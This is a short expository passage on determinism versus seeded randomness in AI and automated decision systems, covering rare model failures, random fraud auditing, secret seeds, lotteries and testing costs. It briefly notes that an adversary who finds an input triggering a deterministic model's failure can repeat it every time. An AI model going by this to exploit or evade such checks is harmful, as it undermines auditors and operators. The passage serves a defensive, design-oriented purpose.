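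Determinism doesn't remove rare failures. GPT-OSS-20B failed more often at temperature zero than at higher settings, and RareTrap found extreme replies from models that always chose the most likely token. In a deterministic system, such failures depend entirely on the input, so anyone who finds an input that triggers one can cause the failure every time.

A fixed rule does the most harm when someone benefits from predicting the system. Suppose a bank's program decides which payments to investigate. If it follows a fixed rule, a thief who finds one kind of payment that gets through can keep making it. If it investigates a random 5 percent of payments of every kind, a thief who makes 60 fraudulent payments has less than a 5 percent chance of avoiding every investigation.

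A secret seed keeps most of the benefits of determinism without this weakness. The program always gives the same output for the same input and seed, so developers and auditors can reproduce its behavior, while an opponent who lacks the seed still faces a random choice. This suggests requiring reproducibility in general, and requiring a fixed response to each input only where nobody gains from predicting it, as is usually the case when deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit. But even without an opponent, a lottery can be the fairest way to divide something scarce, such as visas, among equally deserving people, as Kroll and colleagues point out.

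Seeded randomness still makes testing harder, because a safe output with one seed is weak evidence that outputs with other seeds are safe. Exact reproduction may also require slower calculations, although Token-DiFR avoids this by tolerating small differences. The randomness protects against opponents only while the operator keeps the seed secret.
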